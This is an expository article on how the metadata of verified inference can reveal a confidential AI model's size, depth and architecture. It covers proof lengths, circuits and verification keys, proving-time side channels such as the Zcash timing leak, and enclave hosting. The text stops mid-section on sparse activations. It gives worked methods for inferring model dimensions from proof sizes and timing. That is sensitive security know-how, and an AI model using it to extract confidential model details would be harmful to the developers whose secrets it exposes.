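# What metadata reveals about a confidential AI model when its computation is verified

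## Verified computation, hidden models and what counts as metadata

Verified computation techniques let one party, the prover, show another, the verifier, that it ran a particular computation and reported the result correctly. When the computation is a confidential AI model, the prover must do this without revealing the weights (the learned numbers inside the model) or the architecture (the arrangement of operations that uses those numbers). Two tools for this are zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on cryptography, and attested hardware, in which a chip signs a statement about the code it runs. Both hide the contents of the computation, but the proof still has a size, the run takes time on a particular machine, and anyone on the network path can count the packets that carry the reply. These are examples of metadata, which is everything observable about a computation except its contents, and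 they can carry information about the model.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a proprietary model. A regulator approved one version and now wants proof that this version, not a later or cheaper one, produced the score in a disputed file, but the bank refuses to show the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes nearly the same case, with an auditing company in place of the regulator. The auditor receives a proof, a verification key (public data used to check the proof), a commitment to the model (a short value that binds the bank to its weights without revealing them) and a similar short value for the set of approved inputs. In the United States, banks currently send examiners model cards and validation reports and, according to *ZK-SR117* (2026), fairly often the weights and validation data too. The review takes months, and each additional reviewer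 increases the risk that the weights will leak.

A customer using a language model through an API has the same problem as the regulator. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could make without telling the customer: using a smaller model at busy hours, using coarser number formats, skipping layers, shortening the context, or reducing the reasoning budget. Each change saves money, and none is visible in the text of the answers if made only occasionally.

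### The two routes

In the cryptographic approach, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, then returns each answer with a proof that the user can check against the commitment, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) outlines. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The provider's engineers write the model as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. A key-generation algorithm turns the circuit into a proving key and a verification key, both public. For an input $x$, the provider computes the output $\hat y = f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and produces a proof that $f_\theta(x) - \hat y = 0$. The verifier knows $x$ and $\hat y$. The weights are part of the witness, the inputs that only the provider holds. Checking the proof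 usually takes far less computation than making it.

The verifier's trust here rests on cryptographic assumptions. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute and that a hash function is collision-resistant. It is designed to hide weights and activations (the intermediate values of the computation) from verifiers and auditors. The architecture can still be public. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving statements about trained language models, the public input includes the declared architecture, so the verifier knows it before receiving any proof. More generally, anyone who derives a verification key from a circuit must have the circuit, which reflects the model's shape.

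This route is slow. According to Song, FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system he knows of, needs 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to produce a proof as a production server needs just to read the prompt. Such systems also prove an integer approximation of the model rather than the floating-point arithmetic the server actually runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no zero-knowledge product for inference at any of the four vendors it reviewed.

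On the hardware route the verifier checks a signature. The model runs in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment: an isolated area of a computer in which the hardware encrypts memory, so that the data stay confidential even if someone has compromised the operating system, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes how a secret model gets into such an enclave:

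1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the architecture and stores the files with the host.
2. The host starts the enclave program. This is a generic loader with no secrets in it, so all parties can audit its code.
3. The hardware computes hashes of the program, the operating system and the boot process (the measurements) and signs them. The signed document is the attestation.
4. A key-management service checks the attestation and sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
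5. The enclave decrypts the model, loads it and answers queries.

A verifier who has audited the loader's source code can build the program and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. The attestation only identifies the code, so whether an answer is correct still depends on whether the code is correct. Because one loader can serve many models, the attestation also has to identify the particular weights, for instance by including a hash that the enclave computes after loading them.

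This route requires more trust, but its overhead is lower. Song objects that it moves the trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels (physical or timing traces that reveal what a chip is doing). Pattern Labs and Anthropic add the build environment, since whoever compiles the loader could tamper with it. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the overhead of NVIDIA's confidential computing at 5 to 7% for ordinary serving. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting, so they have a commercial interest in the figure, but they also report a real trial. Pour Demain, a Brussels policy institute, ran GLM-5.1, a model with some 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in enclaves while copying out its internal activations. The overhead in that trial was 33 to 38%, mostly because the copying tool switched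 off an optimisation. The design lets an auditor run a secret test on a developer's secret weights and receive only the agreed results.

### What "reveals nothing else" means

The phrase is hard to define because a verifier may already know a good deal before the proof arrives. Lindell's *How To Simulate It* (2017) explains how cryptographers handle this by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the verifier interacts with the prover. In the other, an algorithm called a simulator is given the public statement but not the secret, and fabricates what the verifier would have received. If no efficient test can distinguish the fabrication from the real interaction, then the verifier could have produced by itself whatever it learns from the proof.

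In Lindell's worked example, the prover claims to know how to colour the points of a public network with three colours so that no two linked points match. In each round, the prover shuffles the colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. The verifier then picks one link, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends, so the verifier sees only two different random colours. A simulator that has no colouring can imitate this exchange by guessing which link the verifier will pick. It commits to two different colours at the ends of that link and meaningless values everywhere else, and it rewinds the verifier and tries again whenever the guess is wrong.

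With $n$ points and $|E|$ links, the protocol runs for $n \cdot |E|$ rounds, and each round contains $n$ commitments. Anyone who counts the messages can work out the size of the network. This reveals nothing secret, because the network is public and the simulator also receives it as input. If the network were secret, the count would leak its size. Message counts could leak information about a hidden AI model in the same way when its architecture is meant to be secret.

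The usual remedy is to give the simulator a little extra information and to write down exactly what it is. This list is the leakage function, $\mathcal{L}$. Let $M$ be the secret model, weights and architecture together, $x$ the query and $y$ the agreed result. The protocol is secure with leakage $\mathcal{L}$ if a simulator $S$ exists such that

$$\text{View}(M, x) \approx_c S\big(x,\, y,\, \mathcal{L}(M, x)\big),$$

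where $\approx_c$ means that no efficient algorithm distinguishes the two sides with more than negligible advantage. Ordinary encryption already works this way. In Lindell's definition the simulator receives the length of the plaintext, and it encrypts a string of zeros of the same length. Encryption never promised to hide how long a message is.

Such a proof of security shows that nothing beyond $\mathcal{L}$ leaks, but not that $\mathcal{L}$ is harmless. *Understanding Leakage in Searchable Encryption* (Boldyreva, Gui and Warinschi, 2024) makes this point with examples from encrypted databases. SEAL, a search scheme with a security proof, leaks an adjustable amount of information about its queries. Using rough knowledge of how queries and data were distributed, Oya and Kerschbaum correctly recovered 23% of the queries after only 500 queries to a collection of 30,109 emails. Their attack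 did not contradict the security proof, because it used only information that the leakage function allowed to leak.

Some metadata falls inside $\mathcal{L}$. Song's leakage function is unusually explicit and contains the token counts that commercial APIs already return, the timing of the streamed text, public upper bounds on size and a fixed size for the proof's container. Depth, width and the use of expert sub-networks are protected, and neither the size of a proof nor its arrival time may depend on them. Song concedes, however, that the present profiles for standard models fix the coarse geometry, and leaves hiding across architectures to later work. Whether a proof appears at all can also leak information. If rounding errors made one proof in $2^{20}$ fail, and the failures depended on hidden values, an observer who sent about a million requests would gain a real advantage.

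The rest of the metadata falls outside the definition. Lindell defines a party's view as its input, its random bits and the messages it receives, which leaves out timing and power consumption. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which proves properties of secret systems, notes that the time taken to generate a certificate may depend on the secret system, and leaves such channels to standard countermeasures. It also warns that a public specification can be so precise that it determines the secret by itself, in which case even flawless cryptography can't keep it hidden.

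### Who can see what

The same computation leaks differently to different people. The table assumes that the cryptography and the enclave work as designed.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Remote verifier | Its own queries and the answers; token counts; the proof or the attestation; their size and time of arrival | Weights, intermediate values, the machine room |
| Network eavesdropper | Addresses; the number, size, direction and timing of encrypted packets | The text of queries and answers; the proof itself |
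| Operator of the host machine | Network traffic; the size of the encrypted weight files; the memory and accelerators in use; the volume of data between processor and accelerator; running time | Anything unencrypted inside the enclave |
| Verifier who controls the building | The number and type of machines, their cabling, power draw and heat; network traffic; everything in the operator's row if it also runs the hosts | The enclave's contents, as long as the chips withstand physical attack |

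The operator's row matters mostly on the hardware route, because a prover who makes zero-knowledge proofs can do so on its own machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the operator fully controls every machine and network resource outside the enclave, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Standard encryption does not hide the length of those files. Whoever controls the building can also attack the chips directly, for example by chilling memory modules to read them after a power cut. The design guide lists this risk among the flaws of the hardware itself.

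### The quantities an observer might infer

Most large language models are transformers, stacks of $L$ similar layers that pass along a vector of $d$ numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). $L$ is the depth and $d$ the width. In the textbook design each layer has four attention matrices of size $d \times d$ and two feed-forward matrices of size $d \times 4d$, which makes $4d^2 + 8d^2 = 12d^2$ parameters. The whole model then has

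$$N \approx 12 \cdot L \cdot d^2$$

parameters, the form that *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives for a feed-forward width of $4d$. The count omits the embedding tables that translate tokens into vectors and back. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192 the result is about 64 billion. So it is with 320 layers and a width of 4,096: an observer who learns $N$ has not yet learned the shape.

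Storage size depends on the number format. This example takes up 129 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 64 at one byte, and 32 at half a byte. An observer who knows the file size but not the format can therefore determine the parameter count only to within a factor of four.

Computation is more regular, because each of the $N$ parameters in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass therefore takes about $2N$ operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds a term for attention to earlier tokens, $2 L n_{\text{ctx}} d$, where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the length of the context. The ratio of this term to $2N$ is $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12d)$, or about 10% for the example model at 10,000 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also includes a term for the vocabulary. Its formula approaches $2N$ as models get larger, so the $2N$ rule is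 least reliable for small models.

All of this describes dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Its storage still reflects the total number of parameters, but it performs only about two operations per token for each active parameter.

A model generates a reply in two phases, which expose different quantities. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and on a long prompt its speed is limited by the arithmetic operations required. In decode, it produces tokens one at a time, and for a single user its speed depends mainly on how many bytes of active weights the machine must fetch from memory and how fast it can fetch them.

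### Why developers keep size secret

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the architecture the same protection as the weights, against both the host and the user. McCann-Sayles and Verma call the fear of leaking either one the biggest reason developers deny auditors deeper access, and they consider even the size of the weights and of the serving code highly sensitive. The reasons are probably commercial. A model's size determines much of the cost of serving it, so a competitor who knows the size can estimate margins, and rivals who learn that a small model gets strong results know what they ought to be able to achieve.

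A rival would value a narrower range than the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic give in a footnote, which says that the largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The opposing view is that keeping these numbers secret achieves little, because outsiders can estimate them from prices, speeds and other evidence.

A model's size is also easy to leak, because it takes few bits to describe. An observation with $k$ possible values leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a proof that comes in one of sixteen sizes reveals at most four bits through its size (finer measures also account for how likely each value is). That is tiny compared with the example model's weights, which run to about a trillion bits. But the range from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters contains only about 24 steps of ten per cent, so fewer than five bits are enough to identify the right step.

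## What a zero-knowledge proof reveals about a model's size and structure

In most zero-knowledge systems, the verifier knows the model's size before the first proof arrives. Zero knowledge protects the witness but not the circuit, because the circuit is part of the statement that the verifier must know to check the proof.

### What is public at each step

Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) built ZKTorch, a compiler that takes an ordinary model file and produces proofs about it. It handles image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models, so it is a convenient example for following a model through the pipeline.

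1. **Model.** The prover starts with a graph whose nodes are layers and whose edges show which output feeds which input. At this point both the weights and the graph can be secret.
2. **Circuit.** The compiler rewrites the graph as a network of "basic blocks", small operations such as an addition, a matrix multiplication or a table lookup. The weights go into the witness. The arrangement of the blocks stays in the circuit.
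3. **Keys.** In the definition that Peng and colleagues give, the circuit that goes into key generation also fixes the length of the public input, of the witness and of the output, so anyone who holds the circuit knows how many secret numbers there are.
4. **Proof.** The prover commits to the arrays of numbers that flow between the blocks and proves block by block that each result is right. The values stay hidden, but the length of the proof does not.
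5. **Check.** The verifier combines the verification key, the input, the output and the proof.

The architecture is therefore no longer secret once the prover gives the verifier the circuit or lets the verifier derive a key from it. In the simulation definition, the simulator also receives the circuit, so the leakage function includes the entire architecture.

### Reading an architecture off its circuit

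To check a general matrix multiplication in ZKTorch, the verifier must know the dimensions $m$ and $n$ of one of the matrices. It needs them to write down the equations it evaluates, which contain the terms $\tau^m - 1$ and $\tau^n - 1$ in encoded form, where $\tau$ is a number fixed during setup.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, reveal even more. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Chen and colleagues turn a kernel of $h$ by $w$ positions into $h \cdot w$ matrix multiplications, each with a matrix whose sides are the numbers of input and output channels. A 3-by-3 kernel therefore appears in the circuit as nine multiplications. The additions that combine their results follow the kernel's movement, so they show the stride (how far the kernel moves each time). A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to a later output,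 appears as an addition block with an edge that skips over the layers in between. The circuit thus reveals the number and order of the network's layers, its kernel sizes, its strides and its residual connections.

A proof can also reveal which non-linear functions a model uses. Circuits handle little besides addition and multiplication well, so for a function such as GELU (a smooth activation function common in transformers), the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table. Prover and verifier must both know the table, which identifies the function. The table's range also gives some indication of how large the model's intermediate values get. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson) shrinks these tables by rescaling the network to remove extreme values.

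Pruning a model sets unimportant weights to zero so that the circuit needs fewer constraints. If the compiler drops multiplications by zero, the circuit's size reflects the number of nonzero weights rather than the nominal parameter count. A public circuit built that way would also show an observer where the zeros are, unless the scheme hides their positions.

The component of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses the experts also has dimensions. ZK-DeepSeek, the version of DeepSeek-V3 built for *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, needs a circuit that sorts 256 experts in eight groups of 32, keeps four groups and then picks eight experts. A verifier who sees this circuit learns that each token uses eight of 256 routed experts, which is most of the information needed to distinguish the number of active parameters from the total.

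*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that explicitly makes the model's architecture public: which neurons connect to which, how many layers there are, and which layer each neuron belongs to. Its proofs take milliseconds but don't give certainty. The prover commits to all the weights and activations, and the verifier then picks a random path of neurons from the output back to the input. For every neuron on the path, the prover opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed it, and the weights on those connections, and the verifier recomputes the neuron. The architecture is public by design because both sides have to agree on what a random parent of a given neuron is, which they can't do if the connections are secret.

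Making the wiring public also stops the prover from substituting a trace from a model of another shape, because that trace would fail the check. The verifier also needs to know the width to judge how strong the check is. Anchuri and colleagues show that if a prover alters one neuron in a layer of $N$, a single random path catches the change with a probability of at most $1/N$. They acknowledge that their protocol is not zero-knowledge, since the prover sends the opened values unencrypted.

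Keeping the wiring secret would not have helped much in this design, because the openings reveal it. They show one step per layer and as many parents as the layer is wide. The commitments are Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs until one remains. To open an entry in a plain Merkle tree, the prover sends about one hash per level, and a tree over seven billion weights has 33 levels. Counting the hashes in a single opening narrows the number of weights to between 4.3 and 8.6 billion.

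### Handing over the key without the circuit

A developer can keep the circuit private and give the verifier only the verification key, which can be very short, but this still reveals information about the circuit. In PLONK, a widely used proof system, the verifier has to know the number of rows in the circuit, rounded up to a power of two, so that number accompanies the key. The rest of the key consists of commitments to the circuit's layout. If these contain no randomness, anyone with a list of candidate architectures can compile each one and compare the resulting commitments with those in the key.

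The bigger difficulty is that a key alone doesn't show what its circuit computes. A dishonest prover could generate one from a circuit that ignores the weights and outputs whatever score suits the bank, and every proof would pass. The verifier therefore needs confirmation that the key belongs to the right kind of circuit. This can come from an auditor who sees the architecture under a confidentiality agreement, or from a further proof about the circuit, as in schemes that conceal it. Verifiers can reasonably insist on deriving the key themselves, but they learn the architecture by doing so.

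Setup can also reveal information about the circuit's size. Groth16, an older system, needs a new setup for each circuit, so anyone who takes part handles data whose size depends on the circuit. PLONK uses one public string for all circuits up to a maximum size, so an outsider who sees only the string learns that maximum.

### Inferring the size from the length of the proof

An observer may have neither the circuit nor the key, such as an eavesdropper who measures the proof's length from its packets. What this observer can infer depends on how that length grows with the circuit's size $n$.

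| Family | Length of the proof | Growth from $n = 2^{30}$ to $2^{31}$ | What the length reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (Groth16, PLONK with KZG commitments) | Fixed | None | Nothing about $n$ |
| Logarithmic (Bulletproofs) | $c \log n$ | 3.3% | $n$ to within a factor of two |
| Polylogarithmic (STARKs) | About $c \log^2 n$ | 6.8% | $n$ to within a factor of two, if the length is stable between runs |
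| Square-root (Ligero) | $c \sqrt{n}$ | 41% | $n$ almost exactly, unless the prover rounds up |

The square-root family reveals the most. Since $n = (\text{length}/c)^2$, a 1% error in the length causes only a 2% error in $n$. In a scheme that sends $\sqrt{n}$ elements of 32 bytes, the proof grows from 1.05 to 1.48 megabytes when $n$ doubles from $2^{30}$.

All of this requires knowing $c$, which varies greatly between proof systems. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a proof for the image classifier ResNet-50 is 85 kilobytes in ZKTorch and 1.27 gigabytes in an earlier system, Mystique. These lengths differ by a factor of about 15,000, so an observer who doesn't know the proof system learns almost nothing from the length. The proof system is usually public, though, because the verifier needs the right software.

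The sumcheck protocol, a component of many proof systems, illustrates how a proof's length can be logarithmic. The prover claims that $2^k$ secret numbers, each with a $k$-bit label, add up to a certain total. In the first round, the prover sends a short polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the sums of the numbers whose labels begin with 0 and 1, respectively. The verifier checks that these two sums add up to the claimed total and replies with a random number, which both sides use to fold the two halves of the list into one. Each round halves the list in this way, so after $k$ rounds a single value remains, which the prover opens from a commitment.

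In a matrix multiplication the numbers to add are products of two factors. The polynomial is then quadratic, and the prover needs three numbers to describe it. With 32 bytes per number, a round costs 96 bytes:

$$2^{30} \text{ entries: } 30 \times 96 = 2{,}880 \text{ bytes}, \qquad 2^{31} \text{ entries: } 31 \times 96 = 2{,}976 \text{ bytes}.$$

A list of $2^{30} + 1$ entries also takes 31 rounds, because the prover pads it with zeros to the next power of two. So an observer who measures 2,976 bytes knows that the list has more than $2^{30}$ entries and at most $2^{31}$. Some implementations send two numbers per round and have the verifier compute the third. The lengths are then 1,920 bytes for 30 rounds and 1,984 bytes for 31, and an observer who knows which variant is running can draw the same conclusion.

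A factor of two gives a rival only a rough estimate of the model's size. If a single sumcheck covered all of a model's parameters, proofs for models with 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would have four possible lengths, which would reveal two bits of information. But real systems rarely prove a whole network in one sumcheck, and layer-by-layer proofs reveal much more.

### Why layer-by-layer proofs reveal depth

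Proof systems based on sumcheck suit layered computations, and Peng and colleagues say this is why so many proof systems for neural networks use it. The prover starts with a claim about the output, reduces it to a claim about the layer below, and continues down to the input. The transcript has one sequence of messages per layer, so a verifier who parses it learns the number of layers.

The two models from the introduction, both with about 64 billion parameters, show what this adds. One has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the other 320 layers and a width of 4,096. Each layer contains six weight matrices. The sumcheck for a matrix multiplication runs over the dimension that the two matrices share, which is the width $d$ for five of the six and $4d$ for the last. If $d = 2^k$, a layer takes $5k + (k+2) = 6k + 2$ rounds. Counting only these six multiplications:

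- 80 layers of width $2^{13}$: $80 \times 80 = 6{,}400$ rounds, or 614,400 bytes.
- 320 layers of width $2^{12}$: $320 \times 74 = 23{,}680$ rounds, or 2,273,280 bytes.

The length of the proof distinguishes these models even though their parameter count does not. An eavesdropper who sees only the total of 614,400 bytes can work out the depth. That total corresponds to 6,400 rounds, and the depth must be 6,400 divided by $6k + 2$. For widths from 1,024 to 32,768, only $k = 13$ gives a whole number, so the model has 80 layers. The width is less certain because the prover pads any width above 4,096 up to 8,192. Since parameters grow with the square of the width, the model could have between 16 and 64 billion parameters.

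This idealised example leaves out the attention scores, the non-linear functions and the commitment openings, all of which add bytes, and a real design may differ from the textbook one. A prover can also merge the claims of many layers into one sumcheck by taking a random combination of them. This shortens the proof, and its length no longer reveals the number of layers, although the verifier still has to know how many claims were combined.

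### Bounds written into the statement

Sometimes the statement being proved contains a size. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for proving that a program has a security hole without showing how to exploit it. The prover keeps the malicious input secret, and the circuit simulates a processor running the program on that input. Because the circuit has a fixed size, it can simulate only a limited number of steps, so the statement includes a bound $T$ on how many steps the program takes to reach the flaw.

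Cuéllar and colleagues point out that $T$ reveals something about the secret, and that other systems disclose more. Pantry and Buffet, which write out every loop in full, publish an upper bound on how many times each loop repeats. vRAM builds its circuit around the instructions that the program executed, and so reveals all of them. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the field needs a formal account of this leakage, which they leave to future work.

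The same observation applies to models, because a transformer is a loop over layers inside a loop over tokens. A Buffet-style compiler would publish a bound for both loops, revealing the model's depth (or a ceiling on it) and the length of the reply. A vRAM-style proof about a mixture-of-experts model would show which experts handled each token.

A prover can set the bound well above the true number of steps, but every unused step adds work, and the part of the Cheesecloth circuit that checks memory grows as $T \log T$ in its basic form. Provers therefore have a reason to keep the bound close to the true value, where it reveals most. Optimisation can make the step count even more revealing. Cheesecloth first runs, in public, the part of the program that does not depend on the secret input, which reduced the proof for the OpenSSL encryption library from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. The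 remaining steps begin where the secret input enters, so the smaller count reveals more about the secret than the larger one did.

Cheesecloth avoids vRAM's problem by choosing the circuit without using the secret run. It estimates from the public program how often each stretch of code might execute, includes that many copies of it in the circuit, and hides the order in which the run visits them. When the program is a secret model, the estimate has to come from something else that is public, such as an agreed maximum size.

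Zero-knowledge virtual machines apply the same idea to programs of any kind. They record a trace with one row per processor cycle and prove that each row follows from the one before. The program can be a generic inference engine that reads the whole model, including its architecture, as secret input, so the public circuit describes only a processor. The length of the trace still depends on the model. If the engine executes four instructions per parameter for each token (load the weight, load the activation, multiply and add), a dense model with seven billion parameters takes 28 billion cycles per token, and a prover would pad the trace to $2^{35}$ rows, about 34 billion. An observer who knows the engine can conclude that the model has between 4.3 and 8.6 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same reasoning gives a range for the number of parameters active per token.

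In practice, provers split such long traces into segments. With segments of $2^{20}$ cycles, the run above takes 26,703 segments, and an observer who can count them learns the number of cycles to within a small fraction of a per cent. To work out the model's size, the observer must still estimate the number of instructions per parameter, and an error there puts the size estimate off by the same factor. A prover can hide the number of segments by merging all the segment proofs into one.

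### Does a constant-size proof hide the scale?

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* also relies on merging proofs. It claims that the length of a proof does not depend on the model's depth or complexity, even for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The method cuts every matrix into small segments and proves each one separately. It then merges the proofs in pairs, replacing each pair with a proof that both are valid, which is no longer than either of them, and repeats this until one proof is left.

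The measurements are consistent with the claim. A proof about a segment of 16 numbers takes 32 to 36 kilobytes, and so does a proof about a multiplication by a matrix with 3.7 million weights. Checking takes about a third of a second in both cases. The benchmarks cover only individual components, not a complete run of the model, so the constant length of a full proof is an extrapolation. It is a safe one because the merging step doesn't depend on how many proofs came before it.

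ZKTorch also merges proofs, but its proof lengths still vary. The table gives the figures that Chen and colleagues report, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Proof | Bytes per thousand parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-UNet | Medical images | 19 million | 1.4 MB | 74 |
| ResNet-50 | Image classifier | 25.6 million | 85 KB | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | Object detector | 34 million | 99 KB | 2.9 |
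| BERT | Text | 110 million | 4.9 MB | 44 |
| RNNT | Speech | 120 million | 59 KB | 0.5 |
| SDXL | Image generator | 3.5 billion | 146 MB | 42 |
| GPT-J | Text | 6 billion | 6.5 MB | 1.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Text | 7 billion | 23 MB | 3.3 |

These proof lengths are a poor measure of model size. GPT-J has 55 times as many parameters as BERT, but its proof is only a third longer. An observer who took LLaMA-2's ratio of parameters to proof length as typical would estimate from BERT's proof that BERT has 1.5 billion parameters, about 14 times the true number.

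The length of a ZKTorch proof mostly reflects how many operations that can't be merged remain after compilation. Of ZKTorch's 20 basic blocks, 13 can be merged, so a thousand matrix multiplications add about as much to the proof as one. The other seven, which include finding a maximum, sorting and copying selected values, add to the proof each time they occur. A second experiment supports this reading. When Chen and colleagues switched off the part of the compiler that replaces operations that don't merge with ones that do, ResNet-50's proof grew from 85 kilobytes to 200 megabytes, about 2,400 times as long, although the model's weights and architecture were unchanged. BERT's proof grew from 4.9 to 155 megabytes.

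The length is therefore more useful as a label. All eight models have different lengths, and the closest pair, ResNet-50 and RetinaNet, differ by 16%. An observer who knows that the hidden model is one of the eight, and who has the same compiler and input sizes, can recognise it by its trace without measuring anything about it. This is called fingerprinting. The number of proofs can also help identify a model. ZKTorch treats SDXL as four parts, two text encoders and two image networks, so four proofs arriving together would suggest a model of that kind.

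Someone who sees only a proof of truly constant length can't use it to measure or fingerprint the model. But a verifier who holds the circuit can read the model's dimensions from the circuit itself. ZK-DeepSeek doesn't test this limit, because DeepSeek-V3's architecture is public. Its method has the same limit, though, because the prover merges the proofs along the model's graph of operations, and a verifier has to know that graph to be sure that no layer is missing.

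Supporting data can reveal a model's dimensions even when the proof doesn't. ZK-DeepSeek publishes a hash for the embedding of each entry in the model's vocabulary so that the verifier can check the input, and the number of hashes is the vocabulary size. The segment proofs would also reveal the model's width if the prover released them, for instance to let several machines share the checking. The embedding step produced 768 segment proofs, each covering 224 numbers, for a prompt of 24 tokens. The total is 172,032 numbers, or 7,168 per token, which is the width of DeepSeek-V3.

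## What the time taken to produce a proof reveals

Proofs of the same length can take longer to produce for some models than for others. A verifier can measure this by timing the gap between sending a query and receiving the proof. Proving time depends on the size of the computation and, in some systems, on the secret values. Two models with the same architecture but different weights share one circuit, so if one consistently takes longer to prove on the same machine, the difference must come from the values.

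### How Zcash's prover leaked the amount of a payment

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide the sender, the recipient and the amount of a payment. Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that it is valid. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson found that the time Zcash's software took to generate this proof depended on the secret amount (*Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, 2020).

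The cause was a shortcut in the prover's arithmetic. To make the proof, the prover computes a long sum

$$s_1 G_1 + s_2 G_2 + \dots + s_n G_n,$$

where each $s_i$ is a secret number from the witness and each $G_i$ is a public point on an elliptic curve. When $s_i$ is zero, the term contributes nothing, so Zcash's prover skipped it. In a talk about the study, Tramèr, in *Linking anonymous transactions via remote side-channel attacks*, explained that the secret numbers are essentially the binary digits of the payment's secrets, including the amount. Each digit 1 costs an addition and each 0 costs nothing, so proving time follows the number of ones. Timing attacks of this kind go back to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that running time can leak secret keys, as zkSecurity's *Kocher's Timing Attack* recounts.

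The number of ones in an amount's binary form is only a rough guide to its size. Larger amounts have more binary digits and usually more ones, but 1,023 has ten ones and 1,024 has one. Stanford University's summary of *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* describes proving time and amount as "strongly correlated". According to Team Stapler's seminar notes on the paper, the differences in time were very slight and gave a general sense of the amount's scale. Monero, the other cryptocurrency in the study, did not have this leak. Team Stapler attribute that to constant-time cryptography, which is code that performs the same operations whatever the secret values are.

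An outsider would have found the Zcash leak hard to exploit, because it is hard to tell remotely when someone's computer starts making a proof. Tramèr names two exceptions: payments at regular intervals, and users who send their proving work to a remote service. Verified inference is a third exception and is easier to exploit, because the verifier sends the query that starts the computation and therefore knows when to start timing.

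The rest of the study shows how small a delay an outsider can detect. It includes an attack that *PING and REJECT* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2019) had already described. The attacker forwards a payment to someone's Zcash node and immediately sends a "ping" message. The node handles messages in order. If the payment is for its owner, the node first performs an extra check that takes about a millisecond, which delays its reply to the ping. With the attacker in London and the node in Zurich, the difference was about 1.5 milliseconds and clearly visible.

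The developers of both currencies fixed these node and wallet attacks, Zcash from release 2.0.7-3 and Monero in release 0.15.0. It is less clear whether the prover was fixed. Tramèr said in his talk that everything he and his colleagues had disclosed was fixed, but the Stanford summary ties the named releases to the other attacks and lists no change to proof generation. A later audit, NCC Group's *Zcash NU5 Review*, still lists operations in the elliptic-curve code that are not constant-time. It rates the risk as low and marks the finding "Reported", while it marks another finding "Fixed".

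Penumbra, another private cryptocurrency, had the same kind of leak. It uses the proof system Groth16, which Zcash had adopted for its Sapling upgrade (Electric Coin Co., *Reducing Shielded Proving Time in Sapling*). *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, by the security auditors Zellic, reports that the proof for spending a coin took 341.2 milliseconds on average when the amount was one unit and 334.8 when it was zero, a difference of 1.9%. The circuit had 34,630 constraints (the equations that the proof covers) in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference. Zellic caution that zero may be a special case, because Penumbra's circuit treats dummy payments differently. Penumbra's developers acknowledged the finding and placed it outside their threat model.

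### Why the zero-knowledge property allows this

The simulation definition of zero-knowledge does not include timing in the verifier's view. A Zcash proof looks the same whatever the transaction amount, so the proof system is zero-knowledge even though the time taken to produce a proof leaks information about the amount.

A stricter definition could include the proof's arrival time in the verifier's view. The simulator would then have to produce a realistic delay without knowing the secret, which it can do only if the delay doesn't depend on the secret. Otherwise, the designer would have to list the delay in the leakage function. The definition would apply to a particular program on a particular machine, since the same proof system can run in constant time in one implementation and not in another.

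*Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger, 2024) found that many software libraries used by provers have running times that depend on secrets. In the paper's attacks, the attacker runs a program on the same processor as the prover and watches which parts of the cache the prover uses. The paper concludes that side-channel attacks from the verifier's end are meaningless because the verifier sees only the proof. That holds for these cache attacks, but a verifier who also measures how long the proof takes to produce has more information than the proof contains.

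### Could sparse activations or quantised weights leak in the same way?

Neural networks have many zeros and small numbers. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative value with zero. Quantisation rounds weights to a small set of values, often 8-bit integers. Whether these zeros and small numbers affect proving time depends on how the prover handles them.

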